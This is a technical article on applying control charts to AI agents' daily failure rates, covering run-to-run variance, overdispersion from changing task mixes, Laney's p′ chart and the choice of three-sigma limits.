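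Most of the agents ran 64 times on each question, using 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 50 from FRAMES, which asks for answers drawn from several documents. The values ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, so the standard deviation on a fixed set of questions would be between 83% and 48% of the binomial figure. The values were too high when there were few repeats. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o's value was 0.43 with two runs per question and 0.30 with 64.

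The researchers treat a high intraclass correlation as the sign of a consistent agent, and they advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rises too. But the correlation can rise even when an agent's results vary more from run to run. On those hardest questions, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with a correlation of 0.30, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with a correlation of 0.63, which the paper presents as a gain in consistency. The published figures imply that the variance within questions was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results changed more between attempts. Its correlation was higher because its accuracy differed widely from question to question, whereas GPT-4o failed nearly all of them. To set limits for a test set, a team needs the variance within tasks, not the correlation.

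### Tasks that flip

Three runs are enough for a rough estimate of that variance. A task flips if it passes at least once and fails at least once. In three independent runs, a task with pass probability *p* flips with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*), so the number of flipped tasks divided by three estimates the variance of the count. If something such as a server outage made many tasks fail in the same run, the count would vary more than this estimate predicts.

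Two studies give enough detail to compare. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) ran 100 database queries three times at temperature 0 with each of three models. Hajimiri and colleagues did the same with 187 tasks on a simulated shopping site, and the table uses their results for a plain agent without memory. The standard deviations are in percentage points.

| Model and tasks | Tasks that flipped | Standard deviation expected from flips | Measured | Binomial |
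|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 100 queries | 21 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.2, 100 queries | 22 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 100 queries | 7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 187 shopping tasks | 22 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 187 shopping tasks | 35 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B, 187 shopping tasks | 29 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

The total number of passes can stay stable while results on individual queries change. DeepSeek 3.2 passed 60, 60 and 64 queries in three runs, yet more than a fifth of the queries flipped between pass and fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flipped on only a third as many queries as the other two models.

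Some of the measured standard deviations are above the expected ones and some are below, and on average the measured variance is about nine-tenths of the variance expected from the flips. This gives no sign that tasks failed together. But with only three repeats per model, the true variance could still be more than twice the expected value. Hajimiri and colleagues also reran any task they saw fail because of a network fault or a browser crash, which removed some of the events that make tasks fail together.

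The ten repeats on SWE-bench Verified give a stronger check. The gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is the share of tasks with mixed results in five runs. Each such task adds 0.2 to 0.3 to the estimated variance, depending on how evenly its results split. For DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, the predicted standard deviation is 1.2 to 1.5 points, and the measured value was 1.5. For Devstral 2 with nano-agent, the prediction is 1.0 to 1.3, and the measured value was 1.1. Scores in eleven of the twelve configurations were consistent with a normal distribution, although that test is weak with only ten values. An agent that repeats a fixed set of tasks therefore looks much like a stable process, and its task-by-task results can predict how much its score will vary.

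### From repeated tests to live traffic

A live agent doesn't receive the same 200 tasks every day, and this alone makes its error rate noisier. Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance of an average score over *n* tasks, with *T* runs at each, as

variance = (variance between tasks) ÷ *n* + (variance within tasks) ÷ (*nT*)

On a fixed test set, the first term drops out because the tasks are the same every time. In live traffic, each task is new and the agent usually attempts it once, so *T* is 1 and both terms remain. They add up to *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) ÷ *n*, the binomial formula again. The formula is therefore correct for live traffic if each day's tasks are a random draw from an unchanging pool, even though some tasks are much harder than others.

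The daily failure count would vary even if the agent were deterministic. If an agent always failed on the same 8% of requests and succeeded on the rest, its nightly test would give the same result every time, as long as its tools also behaved identically. But the number of those failing requests that customers send would still vary by chance, so the daily failure count would still have a standard deviation of 3.8. The exception is recurring traffic, such as a report the agent prepares every morning, which behaves more like a fixed test set.

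Real traffic is also not a random draw from a fixed pool. The mix of requests shifts, providers change their models, and an outage can hit many tasks at once. Hajimiri and colleagues tested three memory methods, which save workflows, skills or lessons from earlier tasks for use in later ones. With these methods, a single failure can affect every later task, so the runs are no longer independent and the order of the tasks matters.

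The benchmark studies don't measure how much all this adds, because none of them followed an agent in service from week to week. Even for the ten repeats on SWE-bench Verified, the paper gives means, spreads and ranges but not the results in time order, so a steady decline from first to last would look the same as random scatter. For the running example, 3.8 failures a day is the least variation to expect from changing requests, and only the agent's own daily record can show how much more there is.

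## Charting the share of tasks that fail

A p-chart is the control chart for a proportion, such as the share of an agent's tasks that fail each day. Its sigma comes from the binomial formula, so the chart is easy to build. However, its limits are too narrow for an agent whose mix of tasks keeps changing.

### Building the chart

A team first chooses the subgroup. Runs in a subgroup should happen under similar conditions, so that a change shows up between points instead of averaging out within one. The running example handles 200 tasks a day, or about eight an hour, which is too few for an hourly chart. A week's 1,400 tasks would give much narrower limits, but a weekly chart can miss a short fault. If an outage makes the agent fail on 20% of tasks for one day, that week's average is 9.7%, which is inside the weekly upper limit of 10.2%. A daily chart would almost certainly signal that day.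 The weekly chart is better at detecting a lasting rise from 8% to 12%. Its first point after the rise has about a 98% chance of signalling, while seven daily points have about an 82% chance of producing at least one signal.

Next the team collects a baseline. Agent SPC's *Statistical process control for AI*, an article by a company that sells control charts for agents, recommends at least 20 to 30 data points. *Continuous Production Eval*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends watching for 7 to 14 days before turning on alerts, so that the baseline covers weekdays and weekends. In the running example, a 25-day baseline is worth the longer wait. Fourteen days would be enough to estimate the centre line fairly well, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points compared with 0.4 for 25 days, but the team would see each weekday only twice and learn little about whether Mondays differ from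 Fridays.

The centre line *p̄* is the total number of failures divided by the total number of tasks. The limits for day *i*, with *n*ᵢ tasks, are

*p̄* ± 3√(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) ÷ *n*ᵢ)

Suppose the agent runs 200 tasks a day for 25 days and fails 420 of the 5,000. The centre line is 8.4% and the limits are 2.5% and 14.3%. One day has 36 failures, or 18%, so the team investigates and learns that a payment service was down all afternoon. The team removes that day, which leaves 384 failures in 4,800 tasks. The centre line is now 8.0%, sigma is 1.92 percentage points, and the limits are 2.2% and 13.8%. On a day with 200 tasks, either 28 or more failures or 4 or fewer would give a signal.

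A team should remove a point from the baseline only when it has found the cause. If nobody had discovered the outage, the day with 36 failures would have stayed in, because this agent might have a day like that every few weeks. If a team deletes every unexplained bad day, its limits will fit a better agent than the one it has, and ordinary new days will set off alarms.

### How many tasks a point needs

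With 50 tasks a day instead of 200, sigma is 3.8 points and the upper limit is 19.5%, so the chart signals only when at least 10 tasks fail. If the agent's true failure rate doubled to 16%, it would average 8 failures a day, and the chart would signal on about 27% of days. With 200 tasks a day, it would signal on about 81% of days.

The small chart also cannot signal an improvement, because its lower limit is −3.5% and even a day with no failures stays above it. For the same reason, it would not warn the team if the grader stopped catching errors.

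To have about an even chance of detecting a rise of *δ* on a single point, the new average has to sit on the upper limit. That requires

*n* = 9*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *δ*²

| True failure rate rises from 8% to | Tasks needed per point |
|---|---|
| 16% | 104 |
| 12% | 414 |
| 10% | 1,656 |

Detecting a rise in the failure rate that is half as large takes four times as many tasks. At an 8% failure rate, 104 is the smallest number of tasks that gives a lower control limit above zero.

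Only graded tasks count towards *n*. *Continuous Production Eval* warns that a team which has a model judge 0.1% of its traffic may get only about 100 verdicts a day, too few to detect a 3% drop in quality. With 100 verdicts, the formula gives an upper limit of 16.1%, and an agent whose failure rate had risen from 8% to 11% would exceed it on about one day in 20. The post advises judging 5% of traffic instead, which would give the same service 5,000 verdicts a day and an upper limit of 9.2%.

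### What a changing mix of tasks does

More tasks make the chart more sensitive to changes in the mix of tasks as well as to changes in the agent. Suppose the agent fails on 5% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. With the usual mix of 80% easy and 20% hard, the overall failure rate is 8%. When the service grows to 1,000 tasks a day, the control limits narrow to 5.4% and 10.6%. If half the tasks are hard one day, the expected failure rate rises to 12.5%, and the chart will almost certainly signal even though the agent has not changed.

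The trouble need not be confined to unusual days. If the share of hard tasks varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the expected failure rate varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, because a hard task is 15 points more likely to fail than an easy one. The binomial formula gives 0.86 points for 1,000 tasks. The two sources of variation are independent, so their variances add:

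√(0.86² + 1.5²) = 1.73 points

The true variation is about twice what the formula predicts. This overdispersion gets worse as the agent handles more tasks, because sampling noise shrinks while variation in the task mix does not. The table's last column assumes that daily rates are roughly normally distributed.

| Tasks a day | Sigma from the formula | Actual standard deviation | Days outside the limits with an unchanged agent |
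|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.92 points | 2.44 points | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.86 points | 1.73 points | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.27 points | 1.52 points | 59% |

A team running 200 tasks a day could tolerate the false alarms. At 1,000 tasks a day, it would get one about once a week, and at 10,000 the chart would be useless.

Real data can look like the bottom row. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, a textbook chapter, lists how many patients English emergency departments saw within four hours in each of 20 weeks, every one with more than 265,000 attendances. Overall, 4.7% of patients waited longer. The binomial limits are only about 0.12 percentage points either side of that average, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them. It would be absurd to look for a separate special cause behind each of the 16.

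### Separate charts, or one chart adjusted for difficulty

The most direct remedy is to chart each type of task separately. At 1,000 tasks a day with the usual mix, the limits are 2.7% and 7.3% for easy tasks and 11.5% and 28.5% for hard ones. A day with more hard tasks changes the number of tasks on each chart but not the expected rates, so it no longer causes false alarms. A real signal also shows the team which type of task has changed.

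Task types can differ in their noise as well as their averages. *AlphaEval* (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, three times on tasks from several professional domains. The scores had a standard deviation of 4.72 points in one domain, where the grader checked whether outputs met fixed constraints, and 1.87 and 3.56 points in two domains where a language model judged the outputs. Three runs are far too few to trust any one of these figures, but a single sigma for all the domains would be hard to defend.

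Each separate chart has a smaller sample. At 200 tasks a day, only 40 are hard, and the upper limit for those is 39%. If the failure rate on hard tasks rose from 20% to 30%, their chart would signal on about one day in nine. Each extra chart also adds its own false alarms, and the categories may not capture what makes tasks differ. Spiegelhalter (2005), in *Handling over-dispersion of performance indicators*, studied emergency readmissions to English hospitals, where most hospitals fell outside limits that should have contained 99.8% of them. Grouping the hospitals into five types hardly helped.

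A team with many types of task can keep them on one chart by adjusting for expected difficulty. It uses the baseline to estimate a failure probability *p*ᵢ for each task from features known before the run, such as the type of request or the length of an uploaded file. It then plots

*z* = (failures − Σ*p*ᵢ) ÷ √(Σ*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ))

with limits at −3 and 3. On the day when half of the 1,000 tasks are hard, the expected count is 500 × 0.05 + 500 × 0.20 = 125 failures, with a standard deviation of 10.2. Anything from 95 to 155 failures is ordinary. On a day with the usual mix, the range is 55 to 105.

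This keeps the chart sensitive. If the agent's failure rate on the usual mix rose from 8% to 12%, the adjusted chart would signal on more than nine days in ten. But its accuracy depends on the estimated probabilities. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study of monitoring for AI that reads chest X-rays, adjusted its charts for patients' age and sex and acknowledged that these may not account for all the variation in cases. For an agent, if the team estimates difficulty from something the agent does, such as the number of steps it takes, a fault that adds steps will make the tasks look harder and the failures look expected. If the team keeps re-estimating the probabilities from recent runs, a lasting decline in performance will also soon look expected.

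### Measuring the variation instead of assuming it

A team that cannot say what makes its days differ can still measure how much they differ and widen the limits to match. The statistician David Laney published a way to do this in 2002, called the p′ (p-prime) chart. Laney's *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)* describes the familiar symptom of limits that "hug" the mean while the points scatter widely, which he has seen most often with very large subgroups.

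Take ten days of failure counts for the larger agent, at 1,000 tasks a day (again invented):

74, 93, 111, 88, 61, 51, 78, 97, 81, 66

On an ordinary p-chart, the third day would be too high and the sixth too low. Laney's method goes as follows.

1. Compute the centre line and each day's binomial sigma as usual. Here they are 8% and 0.858 points.
2. Convert each day's rate into a *z* score, its distance from the centre line in binomial sigmas. The first three are −0.70, 1.52 and 3.61. If the binomial formula were right, the scores would have a standard deviation of 1.
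3. Take the difference between each *z* score and the next, ignoring its sign, and average the differences. The nine differences average 2.25.
4. Divide by 1.128, which is the average gap between two random values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The result is called sigma-z, and here it is 2.0.
5. Set the limits at the centre line plus or minus 3 × (that day's binomial sigma) × sigma-z. Here that is 8 ± 3 × 0.858 × 2.0, or 2.9% and 13.1%.

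All ten days are now inside the limits, and a day when half the tasks are hard usually would be too. Laney's method uses the differences between successive days, following Shewhart's preference for short-run variation. If the failure rate jumped halfway through the baseline and stayed there, only one of those differences would include the jump. The same jump would inflate an ordinary standard deviation, making the limits so wide that the chart would miss it.

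A sigma-z close to 1 means that the binomial formula was adequate. In the original running example, the ten days give a sigma-z of 1.05, which moves the limits from 2.2% and 13.8% to 1.9% and 14.1%. Mohammed and Laney, in *Overdispersion in health care performance data*, therefore see no obvious harm in using the p′ chart routinely. Routine use does some harm when the baseline is short, because the estimate of sigma-z has a standard error of about 30% with ten days of data, compared with about 18% with 25 days.

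Sigma-z can also fall below 1. Mohammed and Laney note that this happens when neighbouring days have similar results. If an agent's failure rate drifts up and down over several weeks, the day-to-day differences are small, so the limits are too narrow and the chart gives false alarms again.

An individuals chart is older and simpler. It treats each day's failure rate as a single measurement, without a binomial formula, and sets the limits at the average plus or minus 2.66 times the average difference between successive days. For the ten days above, the average difference is 1.93 points and the limits are again 2.9% and 13.1%. The two methods always give the same limits when every subgroup is the same size.

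They differ when subgroup sizes vary. Laney (2006), in *Improved Control Charts for Attributes*, objects that an individuals chart has the same limits for every point. In his example, the average subgroup had 12,429 items and one had 15,122, so the limits for that one should have been narrower.

Laney's own method has a different error. It multiplies the binomial sigma by the same factor every day, which is right only if the extra variation shrinks with sample size in the same way as sampling noise. Variation from a changing mix of tasks doesn't shrink that way. Spiegelhalter compared a multiplying factor with an additive method, which estimates the extra variance and adds it to each subgroup's binomial variance, and preferred the additive method. The table applies each method to an agent that usually handles 1,000 tasks a day but only 200 on Saturdays.

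| Method | Limits with 1,000 tasks | Limits with 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary p-chart | 5.4% to 10.6% | 2.2% to 13.8% |
| Individuals chart | 2.9% to 13.1% | 2.9% to 13.1% |
| Laney's p′ chart | 2.9% to 13.1% | 0% to 19.5% |
| Additive method | 2.8% to 13.2% | 0.7% to 15.3% |

If the variation comes from the mix of tasks, the limits in the last row are right. Laney's limits are much too loose on Saturdays, and those of the individuals chart are somewhat too tight. For an agent that handles roughly the same number of tasks each day, the choice hardly matters, and the individuals chart is the easiest to explain.

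All three of the wider charts are less sensitive. If the agent's failure rate rose from 8% to 12% while the task mix kept varying as before, only about a quarter of the 1,000-task days would exceed the 13.1% limit. The chart adjusted for difficulty would signal on more than nine days in ten, so a team that knows why its days differ should adjust for the cause before widening the limits.

### Running the same tasks every day

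A fixed test set keeps the mix of tasks constant. Its score varies less than the binomial formula predicts, so the control limits should come from the measured variation, through an individuals chart or Laney's method with a sigma-z below 1.

The test runs cost money, and they only reveal failures on the kinds of task in the test set. If customers start sending a new kind of request that the agent handles badly, the nightly score won't change. A fixed test set is therefore best used alongside a chart of live traffic.

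A company called MarginLab publishes something close to this. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, it runs Claude Code on 50 tasks from the software benchmark SWE-Bench-Pro every day and flags statistically significant drops. It also reports weekly and monthly totals, which are steadier. In a discussion of the tracker on frontpage, a forum site, one commenter called a daily significance threshold of ±14 points meaningless. Another, who identified themselves as a co-author of the original SWE-bench, said they would run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Few teams would pay for that many runs, which would total at least 1,500 a day compared with MarginLab's 50.

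The 14-point threshold is almost exactly the 95% margin that the binomial formula gives for 50 tasks with a pass rate near one half. If the tracker repeats the same 50 tasks, the actual variation is probably smaller, and limits based on its past results would detect smaller drops without running more tasks.

### Can wider limits hide a real fault?

Suppose the extra variation in the ten days above came from a badly chosen timeout rather than from hard tasks. The timeout makes one tool fail whenever the network is slow, which happens only on some days. Laney's method would measure the resulting scatter, double the width of the limits and leave every day inside them. The team would see no signal on the chart, so a fault that an engineer could fix in an hour would continue indefinitely.

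Spiegelhalter recognised this danger in his own method. The institutions a regulator most wants to find can inflate the estimate of ordinary variation and so escape notice. He recommended estimating that variation in a way that limits the influence of extreme values. The choice of method can matter a good deal. Significance's *Stafford Hospital*, written around the public inquiry into the Mid Staffordshire hospital trust, reports that two ways of setting limits for the same index of hospital deaths produced very different numbers of trusts with higher mortality than expected.

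Laney answers that the extra variation is still common-cause variation, since it is always present, and that the wider limits only describe it correctly. This answer is good but incomplete. The narrow limits would not have led anyone to the timeout either. Engineers would have looked for something special about the third and sixth days, and a team that gets a false alarm every week soon stops responding. But the wider limits do not fix the underlying problem, and Mohammed and Laney themselves caution against adjusting the limits without investigating what causes the overdispersion.

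In practice, the team can treat sigma-z as a finding about the agent and look for its cause. A value of 2 means that about three-quarters of the day-to-day variance comes from something other than sampling noise. The team can recalculate sigma-z within each type of task. If it falls to about 1 for both easy and hard tasks, the mix of tasks explains the excess variance and the team can adjust for it. If it stays near 2, the mix doesn't explain it, and the team can check the time of day, the tools or the grader next. Wider limits are a reasonable stopgap during the search.

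### Who has charted agents so far

There is very little published use of control charts on agents, and what there is says almost nothing about daily failure rates.

The closest research is *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026). It simulated five agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, that questioned one another and stored the answers, some of which went out of date as the simulated world changed. The chart plotted a single number summarising how the group's responses changed over time. With limits fixed from an early stretch of 200 steps, the chart soon signalled repeatedly, although the agents were only learning. Recalculating the limits from the latest 200 steps avoided most of those alarms, but the chart then missed an agent that turned hostile slowly enough. The simulation shows that a fixed baseline can fail for agents with memory. It doesn't show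 how often this would happen on a chart of failure rates, because the plotted number can shift while the agents go on answering correctly.

Most of the rest comes from vendors. Agent SPC claims in an article, without data, that quality scores for language models have a stable mean under normal conditions. In the article's worked example, an agent hallucinates in 0.8% of tests, with a daily standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. By the binomial formula, a standard deviation that small would require about 3,500 test cases a day, although fewer could be enough if the same cases were run every day. Agent SPC also claims on its home page that 78% of quality issues are "caught before impact", but doesn't explain how it got that figure.

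In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown, who sells access to many companies' models through one interface, plotted daily pass rates on SWE-Bench-Pro and gave each model release its own baseline, the median of its first 14 days. Claude Code's baseline was about 54% with the model Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7. Brown then reported that the pass rate had recently fallen to about 52% and called the drop real at the 5% significance level. Brown doesn't give the daily sample size. If it was 50 tasks, as at MarginLab, the lower three-sigma limit for a 65% baseline would be about 45%, so a single day at 52% would not have been a signal.

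Hospitals have gone further with AI systems that are not agents. *State of the AI* describes a radiology team that uses control charts in weekly checks of its deployed models. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* applied control charts to software that outlines organs and tumours for radiotherapy, and flagged 3.0% of the outlined regions, compared with the 4.6% expected for normally distributed data. Both teams could compare each new result with a long record of similar ones. Nobody working on agents has yet published such a record for live traffic, or a value of sigma-z, so a team that wants to know its own agent's overdispersion will have to measure it.

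## Why the limits sit at three sigma, and whether the chart is a hypothesis test

Once a team has measured its agent's sigma, it has to decide how many sigmas from the centre line to put the limits. Nearly every control chart uses three. That number doesn't follow from a theorem, and statisticians have argued for decades about what a point outside the limits means.

### An economic rule

Shewhart began his 1931 book by saying that industry exists to satisfy human wants with as little human effort as possible. He wrote that a routine process is economical only while its results stay within certain limits. A result outside them indicates that the routine has broken down and will stay uneconomical until somebody removes the cause. In *Why Three-Sigma Limits?*, the statistician Wheeler explains the choice of three sigma by pointing to the first word in the title of Shewhart's book, *Economic*.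 He quotes Shewhart's description of the limits as those beyond which "looking for an assignable cause is worthwhile".

Searching for a cause can be worthwhile even if the search may find nothing. In *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, Shewhart (1939) explained the trade-off through the history of factory inspection. Manufacturers first tried to make parts exactly alike. By about 1840 they had found that this was neither possible nor necessary, so they began to work to tolerances instead. Some parts still fell outside the tolerances, and scrapping or reworking them cost money, but so did finding and removing the causes. Shewhart therefore advised reducing the share of defective parts only until the next step in control would cost as much as it saved.

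The number three doesn't follow from that principle. Shewhart chose it because, across a wide range of factory processes, engineers who investigated points outside three-sigma limits usually found a cause.

The rule also doesn't account for costs. It puts the limits in the same place whether a search means stopping a production line or reading 28 transcripts. At best, it suits the typical costs of the processes on which Shewhart and his colleagues tried it, and nobody has published comparable experience with agents. A team can, however, calculate limits from its own costs.

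### How often a stable process gives a signal

If the plotted statistic follows a normal distribution, 99.73% of points from a stable process fall within three sigma of the centre line and 0.27% fall outside. The average run length is the mean number of points before the chart signals. When points are independent and each has probability *q* of falling outside the limits,

average run length = 1 ÷ *q*

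Each point from a stable process has a 0.0027 chance of giving a false signal, so false signals come about 370 points apart on average, but at irregular intervals. A stable process has a 24% chance of at least one in its first 100 points, and half of all charts of stable processes will have had one by the 257th point.

The same formula gives the average number of points a chart needs to detect a real change. If a fault gives each new point a one-in-five chance of falling outside the limits, the chart takes five points on average to signal. A good chart has a long average run length before a change and a short one after it, but moving the limits lengthens both or shortens both.

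Failure counts are only roughly normal. In the running example, with 200 tasks a day and an 8% failure rate, the chart signals at 28 or more failures or at 4 or fewer. Under the binomial formula, an unchanged agent has 28 or more failures on 0.28% of days and 4 or fewer on 0.03%. That is one false signal in about 330 days, close to the textbook 370, but about ten in eleven false signals are on the high side.

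### What the limits cost one agent

Suppose a fault raises the agent's failure rate from 8% to 12% and lasts until the chart signals. Only the upper limit matters here, and the table shows what happens with it at four positions, using exact binomial probabilities and a year of 365 daily points.

| Upper limit | Signals at | False searches a year | Average days to detect the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
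| 2 sigma | 24 failures | 11.2 | 1.9 |
| 2.5 sigma | 26 failures | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 sigma | 28 failures | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| 3.5 sigma | 30 failures | 0.2 | 8.5 |

A normal approximation gives 8.3 false searches a year with two-sigma limits and 0.5 with three-sigma limits. Both figures are too low because unusually high counts are more common than the normal curve predicts.

If the agent has four such faults a year, moving the limit from three sigma to two detects each one 2.7 days sooner, which means about 10.7 fewer days of undetected fault a year. It also adds about 10.2 false searches a year. Two sigma is therefore better than three if a false search does less harm than about 1.05 days of undetected fault.

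This fault causes eight extra failures a day. If the agent drafts replies for a person to check, eight more bad drafts may well cost less than an engineer's afternoon, and the team should keep three sigma. If the agent sends payments, eight more wrong payments almost certainly cost more, and the team should accept the extra searches.

The team has more than those two choices. With four faults a year, 2.5 sigma does the least total harm of the four positions when a false search does as much harm as about half a day to 2.7 days of undetected fault. Three sigma does the least from 2.7 days to about 21. The width of that range may help explain why one rule worked in so many factories. But an agent whose failures are expensive and whose transcripts are easy to read could fall below that range.

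If there is one fault a year instead of four, each of these break-even points falls to a quarter of its value, so the case for wide limits is stronger when faults are rarer.

A false search takes up the engineer's time and may also lead to a needless change to the prompt. With two-sigma limits, this team would run about 15 searches a year, and 11 of them would have nothing to find. With three-sigma limits, only about one search in five would be false. If the team stops looking properly after months of fruitless searches, it will lose the early detection that justified the two-sigma limits.

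### Adding rules for patterns inside the limits

A three-sigma limit is slow to reveal small changes. Engineers have long tried to fix this by adding rules for suspicious patterns inside the limits. The best-known set comes from a handbook that Western Electric published in 1956. It calls for a search after any of these:

- one point beyond three sigma
- two out of three successive points beyond two sigma on the same side
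- four out of five successive points beyond one sigma on the same side
- eight successive points on the same side of the centre line

Each rule adds false signals, even if it seems reasonable by itself. With the three-sigma rule alone, a chart of a stable, normally distributed process gives a false signal every 370 points on average. Adding the eight-in-a-row rule shortens that interval to 153 points, and using all four rules shortens it to 92. On a daily chart, the full set would give about four false signals a year instead of one, but it would detect a lasting shift of one sigma in about 9 points instead of 44.

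Writers on quality variously recommend counting a run of six, seven, eight or nine points on one side of the center line as a signal. If a stable process has an even chance of landing on either side, the average wait for a run of *k* points is 2^*k* − 1 points, which is 63 for a run of six, 127 for seven, 255 for eight and 511 for nine. Requiring one more point in the run therefore roughly halves the rate of false signals.

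The next table applies the eight-in-a-row rule to the upper half of the running chart. About one day in ten has exactly 16 failures, which puts it on the centre line. Here, such a day ends the run.

| | Three-sigma limit alone | Three-sigma limit and eight days in a row above 16 | Two-sigma limit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| False signals a year | 1.0 | 1.3 | 11.2 |
| Days to detect a rise to 10% | 23 | 14 | 5.0 |
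| Days to detect a rise to 12% | 4.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Days to detect a rise to 16% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

For this agent, the eight-in-a-row rule adds only about one false search every four years and detects a rise to 10% nine days sooner. It barely helps with larger faults, because the three-sigma limit usually detects those before eight days have passed. The last row also shows that narrower limits help little with outages. If the failure rate doubles, two-sigma limits detect it only about five hours sooner on average.

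Charts that accumulate evidence from day to day detect small, lasting changes more efficiently than run rules do. But the eight-in-a-row rule needs no calculation, and anyone can see on the chart why it signaled.

A team should choose its rules before it looks at the data. Almost any month of daily counts contains some pattern that looks odd, such as three high Tuesdays or a steady climb over five days. If the team invents a rule to fit that pattern, nobody can say how often an unchanged agent would have triggered the rule.

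### The case against calling it a hypothesis test

A hypothesis test begins with an assumption, such as that the agent's true failure rate is 8%. The statistician calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the assumption were true, and rejects the assumption if that probability is below a level chosen in advance, often 5%. Checking whether a point falls outside three-sigma limits looks like the same procedure with a level of 0.27%.

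Deming insisted that the control chart is not a hypothesis test. His foreword to Shewhart's 1939 book gives part of the reason. The probabilities in a statistical test describe repeated draws from a fixed population. A process that is not in statistical control has no such population, "normal or otherwise", so those probabilities don't apply to it. He thought that inference from uncontrolled data was little better than conjecture. On this view, a control chart can't be used to test whether the population has changed, because its first use is to find out whether a population exists.

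Wheeler makes a similar argument. He says Shewhart's basic distinction is between predictable and unpredictable processes, and that users have to tell from the data which kind a process is. Three-sigma limits "filter out nearly all probable noise" whatever the exact distribution, so the user doesn't have to identify the distribution first.

The chart is also meant to help someone decide whether looking for a cause is worth the time, whereas a hypothesis test is used to judge whether a hypothesis is false. An agent's failure rate is never exactly the same on two days, so with enough tasks a test will always reject the hypothesis that nothing has changed.

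### The case for a model

Woodall reviewed these disputes in 2000 and describes them as frequent and often very intense. He set out to resolve some of them so that practitioners and researchers could communicate better. He and others hold that judging a chart's performance requires a model, meaning an explicit assumption about how the data arise.

The calculations for the running example support this. The table of false searches depends on the binomial formula, and without a formula like it nobody could have worked out whether two-sigma or three-sigma limits were cheaper, or compared a run rule with a narrower limit.

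Practical experience can't fully replace the model, because it gives a team only part of the evidence about how well its limits work. When engineers investigate a signal and find nothing, they don't know whether it was a false alarm or they missed the cause. When the chart gives no signal, they rarely investigate, so a fault the chart misses goes unrecorded.

Shewhart's definition of control, as variation that people can predict within limits, partly supports each side. He explained in 1931 that such prediction means being able to state, at least approximately, the probability that a result will fall within the limits. He didn't require a particular distribution, but he treated the limits as a statement about probability.

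### Skewed counts

Wheeler's claim about noise is not literally true for every distribution, so the choice of model can matter. Chebyshev's inequality, the only guarantee that covers every distribution, allows up to one point in nine to fall outside three sigma, or about 40 false signals a year on a daily chart. For distributions with a single peak, a later theorem lowers the maximum to about 5%, or about 18 false signals a year.

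Most real distributions do far better than that. In the running example, the counts are visibly skewed, but the total rate of false signals is 0.30%, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution. In 1935 the British Standards Institution, influenced by the statistician Egon Pearson, replaced three-sigma limits with limits set at chosen percentiles of the normal distribution. Percentile limits set from the binomial distribution, aiming for 0.135% on each side, would barely change this chart. It would signal at 29 failures instead of 28 at the high end, and at 5 instead of 4 at the low end.

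The approximation gets worse as failures become rarer. Suppose an agent handles 200 tasks a day and fails on 0.5% of them, an average of one a day. The three-sigma limit is just under 4, so the chart signals whenever four or more tasks fail in a day. This would happen on 1.9% of days, or almost seven times a year, even if the agent hadn't changed. Wheeler's position holds up well for an agent that fails 16 times a day but not for one that fails once a day, and finding the failure rate at which it stops holding requires a probability model.

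### Days that resemble their neighbours

An average run length of 370 also depends on each point being independent of the last. An agent's daily failure rates may not be independent. For example, one customer's difficult project might raise the rate every day for two weeks.

An individuals chart estimates sigma from the differences between successive days, so it underestimates the standard deviation when neighbouring days are more alike than days chosen at random. If the correlation between one day's result and the next is 0.5, and it halves with each additional day between results, the estimate is √(1 − 0.5), or 0.71, times the true standard deviation. The three-sigma limits then sit at 2.1 standard deviations, and about 3.4% of points, or one day in 30, fall outside them even though the agent is unchanged. With a correlation of 0.3, about one day in 80 falls outside.

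A statistician on Woodall's side would call these signals false and include the correlation in the model. Someone following Deming could answer that the signals aren't false, because something makes neighbouring days alike and the team should know what it is.

A team that models the correlation stops the alarms but also stops looking for the cause, while a team that treats every signal as a finding may investigate the same customer's project every other day. The sensible course is to adjust for causes the team already understands and can't remove, such as one customer's workload, and to investigate correlation that nobody can explain. Both kinds of correlation produce the same chart, so the team can't tell from the calculation which kind it has.

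### The baseline and what comes after it

The two views suit different stages of the work. Deming's objection is strongest during the baseline period, because any probability a team assigns to an unusual day depends on the process being stable, which the team is still trying to establish.

Three-sigma limits also do well at this stage. In a model of a stable agent with a 25-day baseline, there is about a 7% chance that at least one day falls outside correctly placed three-sigma limits. With two-sigma limits, the chance is about 71%. A team using two sigma would usually conclude that a stable agent was unstable and might start deleting good data.

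Once the team has fixed its limits and compares each new day with them, the procedure is much closer to a repeated hypothesis test. Each morning someone must decide whether to act, and they can make the mistake of reacting to ordinary variation or of missing a real change. Both mistakes have consequences, and Woodall's side is right that we can't know how often each will happen without a statistical model.

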